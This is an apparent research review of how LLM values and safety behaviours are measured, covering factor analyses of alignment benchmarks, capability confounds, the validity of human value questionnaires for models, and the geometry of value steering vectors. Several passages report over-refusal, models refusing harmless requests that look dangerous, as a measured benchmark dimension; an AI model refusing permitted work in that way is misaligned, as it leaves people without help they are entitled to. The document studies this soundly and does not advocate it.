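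The models are not independent cases either. The three Mistral models take the bottom three places, and Anthropic's three models are all in the top four. If the 24 models counted as only nine independent cases, one per developer, the first eigenvalue expected by chance would rise to about 9. That is still far below the observed 22.28, so chance would not explain the general factor. But the factor may reflect differences between developers more than between individual models, because a company that spends heavily on safety training will usually train honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation together. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their data can't distinguish this explanation from a unified trait.

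Developers' scores across categories also suggest more than one dimension. If a single factor explained the scores, a developer ahead in one category would be ahead in all of them. OpenAI's models average 4.43 on robustness to attack, their best category, and 3.90 on honesty. Anthropic's models score 4.77 on safety but 3.92 on robustness, their weakest category.

### Taking out size and capability

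More capable models might handle every scenario better. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyses ten standard benchmarks across 156 models and finds that a single capability factor explains 75 per cent of the variance. Behaviours that depend on capability will therefore vary together to some extent.

Kearns removes the influence of model size from the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks. For each task, Kearns fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its number of parameters, then subtracts the prediction and analyses what remains. The correction lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62 to 49 per cent of the variance. Parallel analysis gives five factors before the correction and six after it.

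In an ordinary factor analysis of the same scores, one factor accounts for 72 per cent of the variance that the factors explain. In Kearns's main model, which lets size predict the factors, the two largest account for 41 and 36 per cent. That model also stretches the scores near the floor and ceiling of each task. A version with the stretched scores but no size term gives 41 and 37 per cent, so the stretching, not the inclusion of size, seems to have split the one large factor in two. Ceilings can therefore matter as much as capability in Petrova and Burden's scores.

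Commercial developers rarely publish the size of their models, so Petrova and Burden use a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. The general factor correlates with it at 0.72 across the 19 models that have an index score. Capability would then account for 52 per cent of the factor. Suppose it affects the 37 behaviours only through the factor:

- The factor's 60 per cent of the total variance divides into 31 points that go with capability and 29 that don't.
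- Removing the 31 points leaves 69 points of variance in all.
- The first component would then explain 29/69, or about 42 per cent.

This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 19 models. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.88, which would put the corrected share from roughly 56 per cent down to 25 per cent.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) applies the correction to a different set of alignment evaluations by regressing every score on a measure of capability. The first component then explains 28.8 per cent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent expected by chance. The share was similar before the correction, and a component fitted to the other evaluations predicts the scores on a held-out one. A general tendency therefore remains among equally capable models, though it leaves most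 of the variance in this set unexplained.

Whether to correct for capability depends on the question. If a capable model behaves better because it notices that a request is a trap, then capability is part of what makes it behave well, and a user who only wants to predict its behaviour has no reason to remove the effect of capability. Someone who wants to know whether honesty and harmlessness are one disposition does have a reason to remove it.

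### Other collections give other counts

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, comes closest to the larger sample that Petrova and Burden call for. A single factor explains 47 per cent of the variance but fits badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should normally be below 0.10, is 0.32. Parallel analysis keeps three factors, which together explain 77 per cent and fit well.

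The first of the three factors is how strictly a model refuses requests. Benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests, such as HarmBench, load on it in one direction, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, loads in the opposite direction. The second factor covers truthfulness (the TruthfulQA benchmark) and one further refusal test, and its correlation with strictness is only 0.01. The third correlates with strictness at 0.65. The second and third factors each rest on only two benchmarks, so it is uncertain exactly what they measure, but the near-zero correlation between truthfulness and strictness is hard to reconcile with a single alignment factor.

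*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests only whether models refuse the harmful requests in the MultiJail benchmark, and finds just one dimension, with a dominant eigenvalue ratio of 7.37. The ratio of the first component to the second in Petrova and Burden's data is almost the same, at 7.7. The 2026 paper infers that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, but scores alone can't establish this, since developers may train all the refusals together.

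The smallest collection shows how fragile these results can be. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the first component of agent-safety and capability scores for 18 models explains 48.7 per cent of the variance, but the component changes when the researchers leave out Meta's models. When they use ranks instead of raw scores, it explains only 40.8 per cent, and parallel analysis retains no factors. They decline to infer a latent safety factor, which seems right. Petrova and Burden's first factor exceeds the chance level by a much wider margin, but they don't report how it changes when one developer's models are left out.

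### Whether a model counts as one respondent

All these analyses give a model one score for each trait, as psychologists do with people. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, tested how much of a score depends on the model rather than on its system prompt. They combined five models with five system prompts (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and had the 25 combinations judge one another's answers to everyday questions. Each judge saw two answers and picked the one that better fit a written list of criteria for kindness. The final scores gave more weight to judges that scored well themselves.

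The split of the variance follows from the law of total variance. For a score T and a model m:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | m)] + Var(E[T | m])

The first term measures how much scores vary between prompts within the same model, and makes up 79 per cent of the total. The second measures how far the five models' averages differ, and makes up the other 21 per cent. Chang and colleagues conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

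The 21 per cent is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In a table of 25 unrelated numbers, the averages of the five rows would by chance account for 4/24, or 17 per cent, of the variance. The first term also includes any interaction, such as a Taoist prompt that makes one model kinder and another less kind. A model's disposition persists only if its average effect is large compared with these interactions, and the published split doesn't separate average effects from interactions. The 79 per cent also depends on the choice of prompts, since five similar personas would have produced less variation than personas as different as a Taoist and a corporate one.

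Even so, such a study measures a model together with its prompt. The general factor in the 24 models describes how they differ under the conditions Petrova and Burden set up. If an operator adds a persona, a model may change by more than the difference between it and its competitors, possibly in a way the factor doesn't describe.

### Contested values

Most of the 37 behaviours are agreed norms, so a developer can try to improve all of them, and positive correlations between them are unsurprising. People disagree about which direction is better for contested values, and prioritising one value often means giving another less weight, so a similar factor analysis should find both positive and negative correlations. Strictness in refusing already involves a trade-off of this kind, because a model that refuses more harmful requests also tends to refuse more harmless ones.

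The first difficulty is that models differ little on such questions. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,262 dilemmas about traits such as assertiveness and empathy, then asked ten people to choose an action in each and 25 models to give a definite recommendation. Where the people split evenly, a single model asked repeatedly still favoured the same action more than 91 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers took one answer each from ten models of different families, at least 83 per cent favoured the same action. Factor analysis relies on differences between cases, and these models lack most of the differences found among people.

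*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same convergence. The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and used the choices to calculate how much each model values each outcome. More capable models had more similar valuations. A component analysis of all 23 might therefore again produce a component that reflects capability, with the weaker models scattered and the stronger ones close together.

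Mazeika and colleagues measured models' preferences over 150 US policy proposals. They simulated the preferences of more than 30 politicians, as well as party averages, by having Llama 3.3 70B play each one, then ran a principal component analysis on models and politicians together. The first component runs from the political left to the political right, and most of the models are close together in the plot.

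This is not evidence that models' political values have one dimension, because a component captures the largest variation in the data, and little of that variation comes from the models. The left-right axis mostly describes differences among politicians as simulated by one language model. The published account reports neither the share of variance each component explains nor a test for the number of components. The Center for AI Safety continues to collect forced choices from newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, for its *AI Values Dashboard*. The dashboard ranks people, companies and countries for six models, but six models are too few for a factor analysis.

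*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) builds the political space from real parliamentarians alone and places eight models in it afterwards, so the models can't distort the axes. On Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, most of the models agree more with parties further to the left, but the lean depends on the instrument. Because the axes come only from parliamentarians, this design can't reveal a dimension on which models differ but parliamentarians don't.

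EigenBench provides a little direct evidence. Chang and colleagues also scored eight models, without personas, on conservatism and on deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its use to people. The published scores for the two correlate at −0.85, or −0.68 without Kimi K2, the most extreme case. Kindness correlates at −0.30 with conservatism and 0.46 with deep ecology, but with eight models neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. A single contested dimension would produce the negative correlation between conservatism and deep ecology, but two value systems can't show how many dimensions a longer list would need.

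Broader sets of judgments seem to need many dimensions. *Who Owns That?* (2026) compares people's and models' intuitions about ownership. Covering 80 per cent of the variance takes 14 components for the models' answers and 18 for people's. Models even differ on what kindness means. When Chang and colleagues fitted the judgments of 37 models, their predictions kept improving until they allowed each judge and each judged model about 30 coordinates.

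### Four axes in Claude's conversations

In Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), Matt Kearney and colleagues studied the values Claude expresses in ordinary use. They sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, divided equally among three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of 339 values as present or absent in Claude's answers. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, and looked for values that tend to occur together.

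They report four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigour, depth against brevity, and candour against execution. Together these capture 15 per cent of the variation, which The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* describes as the variation left after the controls. The axes are real patterns, since four axes would capture little more than 1 per cent if the 339 values were unrelated. But 85 per cent of the variation lies outside them, so they are a convenient summary and don't show that the values form only a few dimensions. Some of that 85 per cent must be labelling error, which no number of axes could capture.

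Only two of the four axes are real oppositions. The Decoder reports that more deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigour, but that depth and brevity could appear in the same conversation, as could candour and execution. Most of the values concern how an assistant should answer, and none of the axes resembles a conflict between tradition and autonomy. The axis between deference and caution comes closest to a contested value, because people disagree about how far a model should protect users from their own choices.

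The axes describe differences between conversations, and the three models differ little along them. On deference against caution, Opus 4.7 averages 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, while Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 average 0.14 and 0.09 towards deference. With equal numbers of conversations per model, differences between these averages account for about 3 per cent of the variance on that axis. Three models from one developer could not establish a dimension along which models vary, even if the differences were larger. Anthropic has not yet tested whether its axes can be steered, and lists this as future work.

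## Whether questionnaires measure the same values in models as in people

Few research teams can examine the values in hundreds of thousands of conversations, so most give a model a questionnaire written for people. This is often Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for those close to them, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much they resemble that person. A value's score is the average rating of its items. In people, these scores help to predict behaviour. They would mean the same thing in a model only if its answers had a structure similar to that of people's answers and also predicted its behaviour.

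### Where a sample of answers comes from

Factor analysis needs many respondents who differ from one another. To get them from language models, researchers can ask one model the same questions many times, ask one model to play many people, or ask many models. The respondents differ for a different reason in each case, so the same questionnaire can yield different factors.

Giving a model the same questionnaire repeatedly often produces identical answers. A model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at three temperatures, and most items got the same answer every time. An item whose answer never varies has no correlation with other items, so factor analysis can't use it.

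Personas make a model's answers vary, but the researcher chooses how the personas differ, and personas that differ only in their politics will tend to produce a political factor. The instruction also affects the answers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions based on the World Values Survey and named a country in three ways: as the user's home, as the home of a character to play, or as the place whose people's answers the model should predict. For three of the four models, asking for a prediction moved the answers most consistently towards those of real respondents.

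A sample of many models is the closest equivalent to a sample of people, but it is small, and repeated runs can make it look larger. Juan Manuel Contreras, in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 25 models rate 240 statements about their own behaviour 30 times each. The main factor analysis used half of the runs, or 375 rows of answers. Under a formula from random matrix theory, the largest eigenvalue expected by chance is about 3.2 for 375 independent respondents, but about 16.8 for 25. A factor with an eigenvalue between these limits would appear to exceed chance only because repeated runs were counted as new respondents.

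Contreras therefore weighted the rows so that each model counted once. Parallel analysis still suggested many small factors, which Contreras attributed to the method of measurement. Contreras compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five, the smallest number. The loadings were almost identical in the two halves of the runs, but both halves contain the same 25 models. The loadings also stayed similar when Contreras left out one developer at a time, except that the verbosity factor changed considerably without OpenAI's four models. The five factors therefore describe this set of models fairly well, but their number is partly Contreras's choice.

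In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) avoid factor analysis and Cronbach's alpha. They argue that nobody has yet established which variations among models count as individual differences.

### Early failures with personality tests

Researchers first looked for human factors in personality questionnaires, whose structure in people is well known. Many of these contain reverse-keyed items, which describe the opposite of the trait. Sühr and colleagues used them to measure agreement bias, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says:

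bias = (mean score on ordinary items) − (mean score on reverse-keyed items after flipping)

Someone who answers 4 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" scores 4 on the first and, once the scale is flipped, 2 on the second. The difference of 2 is their bias toward agreeing. The average bias was close to zero among about a million people, 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's bias was high but within the human range, since 11 per cent of people had at least as much.

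The three models then answered a 60-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits while playing 100 personas each. None of them reproduced the five factors. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, did not reveal this: when GPT-4 could see its earlier answers, its average alpha was 0.92, compared with 0.87 in people. A statistical model with one factor per trait also fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, with a comparative fit index (CFI) of 0.78 against 0.79. But when the researchers split each trait into its three published facets, the CFI rose to 0.90 in people and fell to 0.55 in GPT-4.

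In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) ran two questionnaires about 400 times on each of three GPT models, using random temperatures and no personas. They compared the answers with those of 365 people. They had to exclude one model because some of its answers never varied. In the other two, the first factor on a general personality test consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from unrelated traits. Agreement bias would produce this pattern, because it pushes ordinary and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions after scoring.

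The sadistic cruelty scale did not measure the same trait in GPT-3.5 as in people. GPT-3.5's cruelty scores correlated at 0.40 with its scores on honesty and humility, whereas in people the correlation was −0.33. Average scores alone would have suggested a safety problem, because GPT-3.5 scored above the human sample on cruelty.

### When the Schwartz circle appears

These failures concern older models and personality traits. For values, Rozen and colleagues found that under some conditions a model's answers are structured like people's. They calculated the correlations between 19 values across 300 runs and used multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that strongly correlated ones lie close together. They then rotated each map to match one based on 53,472 people and added up the squared distances between matching points, so zero would be a perfect match. The table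 gives the results at temperature 0 for the five models with complete data.

| Model | Plain prompt | Name only | Age, gender, job and hobby | Persona written by the model | One stated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
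| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The answers hardly varied under the plain prompt, so the correlations reflected little except noise. GPT-4's priorities also differed from people's. It ranked obedience to rules first and care for close others 18th, while people rank obedience 16th and care first.

When the prompt stated one priority (the last column), Rozen and colleagues found that the stated value got the highest score and that the other scores fell off along a wave with distance around the circle. This largely explains the human-like map. Put value i at angle θᵢ and suppose that stating value a gives value i the score cos(θᵢ − θₐ). If the stated values are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between values i and j across runs is

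r(i, j) = cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)

which is exactly Schwartz's circle. Now suppose that a researcher uses the same model but states only tradition or the value opposite to it. Every score then moves up and down with that one contrast, all correlations become 1 or −1, and factor analysis returns a single dimension. The model is the same in both cases, and the choice of personas alone decides whether there are two dimensions or one.

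The model fills in the other 18 values much as people would, but this shows what it has learned about people rather than how its own dispositions are structured. These maps also cannot establish the number of dimensions, because the method always plots the values in two dimensions.

A resemblance to human structure also needs a comparison with chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared the factor loadings of simulated and real employees using Tucker's φ, the cosine similarity between two columns of loadings. On a work-engagement scale, φ averaged 0.86 for the 37 models, but it still averaged 0.76 when the researchers shuffled the item labels, and ten models did no better than their shuffled versions. On a work-performance scale, φ was 0.83 and shuffling reduced it to 0.37, so the match was convincing only on the work-performance scale.

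### Wording, answer order, scale and language

Jung and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral foundations, then rephrased every item to see whether the answers changed. They also gave both versions to 150 people, since people don't answer paraphrases identically either. Most models were about as consistent as the people. The exceptions were mainly small models on the racism scale. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon usually left at least 75 per cent of the answers unchanged.

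Reversing the order of the answer options changed the answers much more. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers on the sexism scale, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28 per cent on the racism scale, both close to what random choice would produce. Researchers often average the scores from both orders, but this can hide the problem. On a scale from 1 to 6, a model that always picks the first option scores 1 in one order and 6 in the other, and its average of 3.5 looks like a moderate opinion.

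Rewording has a larger effect when it hides what an item measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, rewrote 84 items this way for eight open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. They calculated the share of variance in a model's item scores explained by the trait or value each item measures. With the rewritten items, this share fell from 49 to 24 per cent for the personality test, and it fell in all eight models. For the 40-item PVQ it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, which could be due to chance (p = 0.078). At least for personality, then, part of the models' apparent consistency comes from recognising which trait an item measures.

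Instruction tuning seems to strengthen this effect. Across four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the share for the original PVQ items rose from 42 per cent in the base models to 61 per cent in the tuned ones, while the share for the rewritten items stayed at 45 per cent. Four pairs are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that instruction tuning makes models better at giving matching answers to items that visibly belong together.

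Changing the format altogether can change how the models rank. Contreras measured the same tendencies in 25 models with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four possible actions, and the two rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. There is less evidence on the number of scale points. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that models' answers matched human answers least well on items with a seven-point scale, but all of these items came from the work-engagement questionnaire, so the cause could equally be the questionnaire's content.

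A model's answers can also depend on whether it sees the whole questionnaire at once. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė split their questionnaire into twelve separate requests, subscale scores shifted substantially in the five models tested, most of all in Llama 4 Maverick. Rozen and colleagues gave the Llama models one item at a time and found no significant change when they analysed value rankings and correlations. The results are compatible, because scores can all shift while the relations between them stay the same.

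The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict over translation. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' value scores on English and Chinese versions of a test, found correlations between 0.954 and 0.991, and concluded that value profiles are effectively invariant to language. But a correlation doesn't change when all scores shift by the same amount. It also stays high if tradition and security move closer together, as long as the large differences between values persist. The result supports comparing the order of a model's priorities across these two languages, but not the levels of its scores. In the Lithuanian data, levels shifted by 0.13 points for GPT-5.4 mini and by up to 0.80 for one version of Grok 4.1.

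### What the answers predict

Jung and colleagues compared models' answers to each questionnaire with their behaviour in a related task. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advised on moral dilemmas. Scores on the questionnaires correlated with each other as expected. Sexism and racism, for example, correlated at 0.47, although with 17 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The correlations between questionnaire scores and task behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but used many words such as "warm" and "generous" in its letters for women.

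Campbell and Fiske's table of traits and methods would show this mismatch, but the tasks are also imperfect criteria. Describing women as warm is a different behaviour from agreeing that women are too easily offended, and safety training may suppress one but not the other.

Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong things for language models, and Contreras designed the new items to rule out this problem. The items cover typical assistant behaviour, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. Their five factors are responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 answers to 20 everyday prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these answers, and three language models rated all 2,500.

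Models' self-descriptions correlated with human ratings at only 0.09 on average, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Unreliable human ratings can't explain the weak correlation. People's ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect questionnaire could have reached a correlation of about √0.62 = 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the only moderate correlation, 0.40, and with 25 models even that is not distinguishable from zero.

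On responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the language-model judges (0.53) than with the human raters (0.18). The difference is only just significant, but it is a reason to be cautious about studies that check a model's self-description against another model's ratings.

The five factors mostly describe how an assistant answers, not which contested values it favours. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has the best material for testing contested values. It uses 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns or Reddit, each with five answers written by GPT-4o. People rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts and filled in the 21-item PVQ. An answer counts as a measure of tradition, for instance, if how similar people rate it to their own thoughts has a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much they value tradition.

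This is a clear improvement on asking annotators which value a text seems to express. Han, Choi and colleagues tested samples from two datasets labelled that way, and the labels matched the values of the people who identified with the texts in only 5 and 10 per cent of cases. But individual items are less certain than the method suggests. The researchers tested 520 answers against ten values, with about 46 raters per answer. Of the 5,200 correlations, 549 passed their threshold, and about 220 would have passed by chance if no answer were related to any value. The set as a whole measures values in people, but a sizeable minority of its labels may be due to chance.

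When 44 models rated the answers on the same scale as the human raters, alpha ranged from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. Alpha rises with the number of items, so these figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they look. With about 29 items, the average per value, an alpha of 0.76 requires an average correlation between items of only about 0.10. People selected the items, so their validity for models remains to be shown.

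Song and colleagues used the same material without asking for ratings. They calculated the probability that a model would produce each prepared answer, and ranked the ten values by the average log-probability of their answers. Two versions of the PVQ gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74. The correlation between rankings from the 40-item PVQ and rankings from the probabilities averaged only 0.31, and ranged from 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B to −0.08 for Qwen3 30B. The value an answer belonged to explained 4 per cent of the variance in log-probabilities, no more than random labels would. Human ratings of the same answers did show a weak value structure.

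The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on many things besides values. Each additional word lowers it, and the answer's style may too. Song and colleagues repeated the comparison with per-token averages, and the gap remained. But people gave ratings while the models supplied probabilities, so the contrast between people and models partly reflects the difference in method. The finding is strong evidence that PVQ scores don't carry over to this measure of behaviour, but weaker evidence that models lack value dispositions.

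### Questionnaires as a measure of steering

Much of this evidence compares different models, whereas a steering study compares the same model with and without steering. A questionnaire that fails to rank 25 models by their behaviour could still detect a change in one of them. Studies in which researchers changed a single model are therefore more relevant here.

Song and colleagues made two such comparisons. They told seven models to answer as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, and compared the shifts across the ten values with real group differences in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity between the shifts and the real differences was 0.60 on the 40-item PVQ, but −0.03 when the shifts were measured in the probabilities of everyday answers. Instruction tuning also changed both measures, but the changes on the PVQ did not match those in the answers (cosine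 −0.10). In both cases, a reader might take the change on the questionnaire for a change in values, but the everyday answers changed differently.

A steering vector could raise a model's score for a value without making the model favour that value. Suppose a researcher extracts a tradition vector from texts that praise customs and religion, adds it to the residual stream, and finds a higher tradition score on the PVQ. The vector may have made the model favour tradition, or only words about tradition, which the PVQ items contain. When GPT-4o wrote answers to express a particular value, only 11 per cent of them met the *Value Portrait* threshold for that value. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because a single answer is a weak measure of anyone's values. But a vector built from such texts may encode the language associated with a value more than the preferences of people who hold it.

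Questionnaires can also understate or overstate spillover. Items that name their value clearly make it easier to move one score alone, so two values may look more separable than they are in behaviour. If steering works like a prompt that states one value, the model may also adjust its other answers to match descriptions of Schwartz's circle in its training data. Scores for conflicting values would then fall even if the behaviour related to those values stayed the same.

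The usual scoring method can also hide spillover. To correct for people who give high ratings to everything, researchers subtract a respondent's average over all items from each score. Suppose steering raises tradition by 1 point and each of the other 18 values by 0.5. The average rises by about 0.53. After the correction, tradition is up by 0.47 and every other value is down by 0.03, so the steering looks almost perfectly selective. A steering study should therefore report the uncorrected scores too.

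A higher PVQ score after steering is thus evidence that the vector affects how the model answers statements about the value. It doesn't show that the model will act on the value, or that two values can be steered separately outside the questionnaire. To support those claims, a study needs a second measure whose items don't name the value, and human ratings of at least some of the text. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han and colleagues test steering with two versions of the PVQ, dilemmas that force a choice between values, and the *Value Portrait* items. If a vector changes the PVQ scores but not the choices in the dilemmas, its effect is probably confined to the questionnaire.

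## How value directions are arranged inside a model

Because value directions are vectors, researchers can compare them directly, as well as studying what a model writes in questionnaires and everyday answers. The angles between the directions give a first, imperfect indication of which values are likely to change together when the model is steered.

### Twenty directions against the Schwartz circle

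Abootorabi and colleagues built 26,428 contrast examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses one of 20 values, and a value-neutral answer. Nearly all come from a collection of arguments that annotators had labelled with values. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question, kept its premise as the positive answer, and had a language model write the neutral one. They then sampled 200 examples per value and extracted the vectors at the layer where positive and neutral answers were easiest to tell apart.

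Next they centred the vectors, which means that they subtracted the average of all 20 from each one. They calculated the cosine similarity for each of the 190 pairs and compared it with the similarity that Schwartz's circle predicts. With the values numbered from 1 to 20 around the circle, the prediction for values i and j is

T(i, j) = cos(18° × min(|i − j|, 20 − |i − j|))

The minimum is the shorter distance around the circle, so values 1 and 20 are one step apart, not 19. Tradition and conformity to rules are neighbours, so their predicted similarity is cos 18° = 0.95. Values five steps apart have a predicted similarity of 0. Tradition and independent thought are ten steps apart, so their predicted similarity is −1.

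The main measure of fit is a rank correlation, which is 1 when the observed and predicted similarities put the 190 pairs in the same order. The table lists this correlation for seven ways of making a vector and for the model's average activations without steering.

| How the vector is made | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, instruction-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference between sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
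| Mean difference between activations (contrastive extraction) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Rotation towards the mean difference | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Gradual path guided by a classifier | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| No steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Optimised on preferences between answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Optimised on answer probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Approximation of one training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

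The first four methods start from the difference in the model's activations between positive and neutral answers. The last three look for a vector that makes the model prefer the positive answer, so they can settle on any direction that flips the answer, whether or not the model uses it to represent the value. Abootorabi and colleagues give this as the reason for the near-zero fit.

They add that both groups steer the target value about equally well, which is roughly true of Qwen but not of Llama. On Qwen, the vectors optimised on behaviour raise the share of value-aligned choices by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, and the others raise it by 9.4 to 11.7. On Llama, the optimised vectors raise it by only 6.0 to 7.5 points, while three of the other four methods raise it by 17.6 to 19.9. Part of the poor fit on Llama may therefore come from weaker vectors.

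### How strong the match is

The correlation of 0.51 is the same when calculated as an ordinary linear correlation, so the circle accounts for about 26 per cent of the variance in the similarities. After instruction tuning, the share falls to 11 per cent. This lower figure matters more in practice because most people use instruction-tuned models, but it comes from a single pair of models. Even a model with perfectly human values would not reach a correlation of 1, because questionnaire data from people fit the circle only approximately and the even spacing of 18° is an idealisation.

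Rank correlations also ignore the size of the differences. In the unsteered activations of the Qwen base model, values from the same family are on average only 0.0009 more similar than values from opposing groups. The gap is 0.40 for the sparse autoencoder vectors. The unsteered model shows the right order only faintly, and contrasting positive with neutral answers makes it far clearer.

The published p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹³, are too low because they were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent observations. All the pairs come from 20 vectors, and an error in one vector changes 19 similarities. A fairer test would shuffle the names of the 20 values many times and recalculate the correlation after each shuffle. The strongest correlations would probably pass. On Qwen, the sparse autoencoder vectors still reach a correlation of 0.45 with entirely new examples and 0.44 with paraphrased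 ones. The correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned model are less likely to pass.

The overlap between labels is a bigger concern. About 9,300 arguments produced some 25,500 examples, so the average argument counts as an example of nearly three values. If annotators often label the same argument with both security and conformity, the two vectors will be similar because they are computed from many of the same arguments. Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sample that favours arguments with a single label. On Qwen, the fit fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for the sparse autoencoder vectors and from 0.46 to 0.32 for contrastive extraction. On Llama, contrastive extraction fell only from 0.50 to 0.43.

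The fit of the unsteered activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12 on Qwen. The researchers take this as a sign that changing the sample caused part of the decline. But overlapping labels would inflate the fit of unsteered activations too, so this drop doesn't rule them out as a cause. Only about half of the new sample had a single label, and a fully single-label sample might give an even lower figure.

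The fit improves with size within a model family. With contrastive extraction, it rises from 0.25 in the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter version, and from 0.13 in the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.41 in the 12-billion-parameter version. Comparisons between families are less reliable. The 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 reaches 0.38, less than a Qwen model an eighth its size. The same method gives a fit of 0.37 on Llama 3.1 8B in the comparison of model families and 0.50 in the comparison of methods, a difference as large as many of those between models. No tested model has more than 32 billion parameters.

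The results are similar for a second theory, moral foundations theory. In three of the four activation-based methods, vectors for foundations in the same group (individualizing or binding) are more alike than vectors for foundations in different groups, by about 0.09 to 0.10 in cosine similarity. For the vectors optimised on behaviour, the difference is close to zero or negative. This test is coarser because six foundations make only 15 pairs.

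### What centring hides

Suppose that two value vectors have a large component c in common and differ by a small component a:

v₁ = c + a

v₂ = c − a

Suppose the vectors for two values are v₁ = c + a and v₂ = c − a, where c and a are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 0.2. The dot product of v₁ and v₂ is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and each has a squared length of 1.04, so their cosine similarity is 0.96/1.04 ≈ 0.92, which means they point in almost the same direction. Centring subtracts their average, c, and leaves a and −a, which point in opposite directions and have a cosine similarity of −1.

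Values can therefore share one large direction and still differ in an orderly way. Centring brings out these differences, so it is the right choice for a comparison with Schwartz's circle. But contrastive steering normally adds the uncentred vector. Adding v₁ moves the stream 92 per cent as far along v₂ as along v₁, at least until later layers transform it. Adding a alone would push the two values apart, but a is only about a fifth as long as v₁, so it would need a much larger multiplier to reach the same length.

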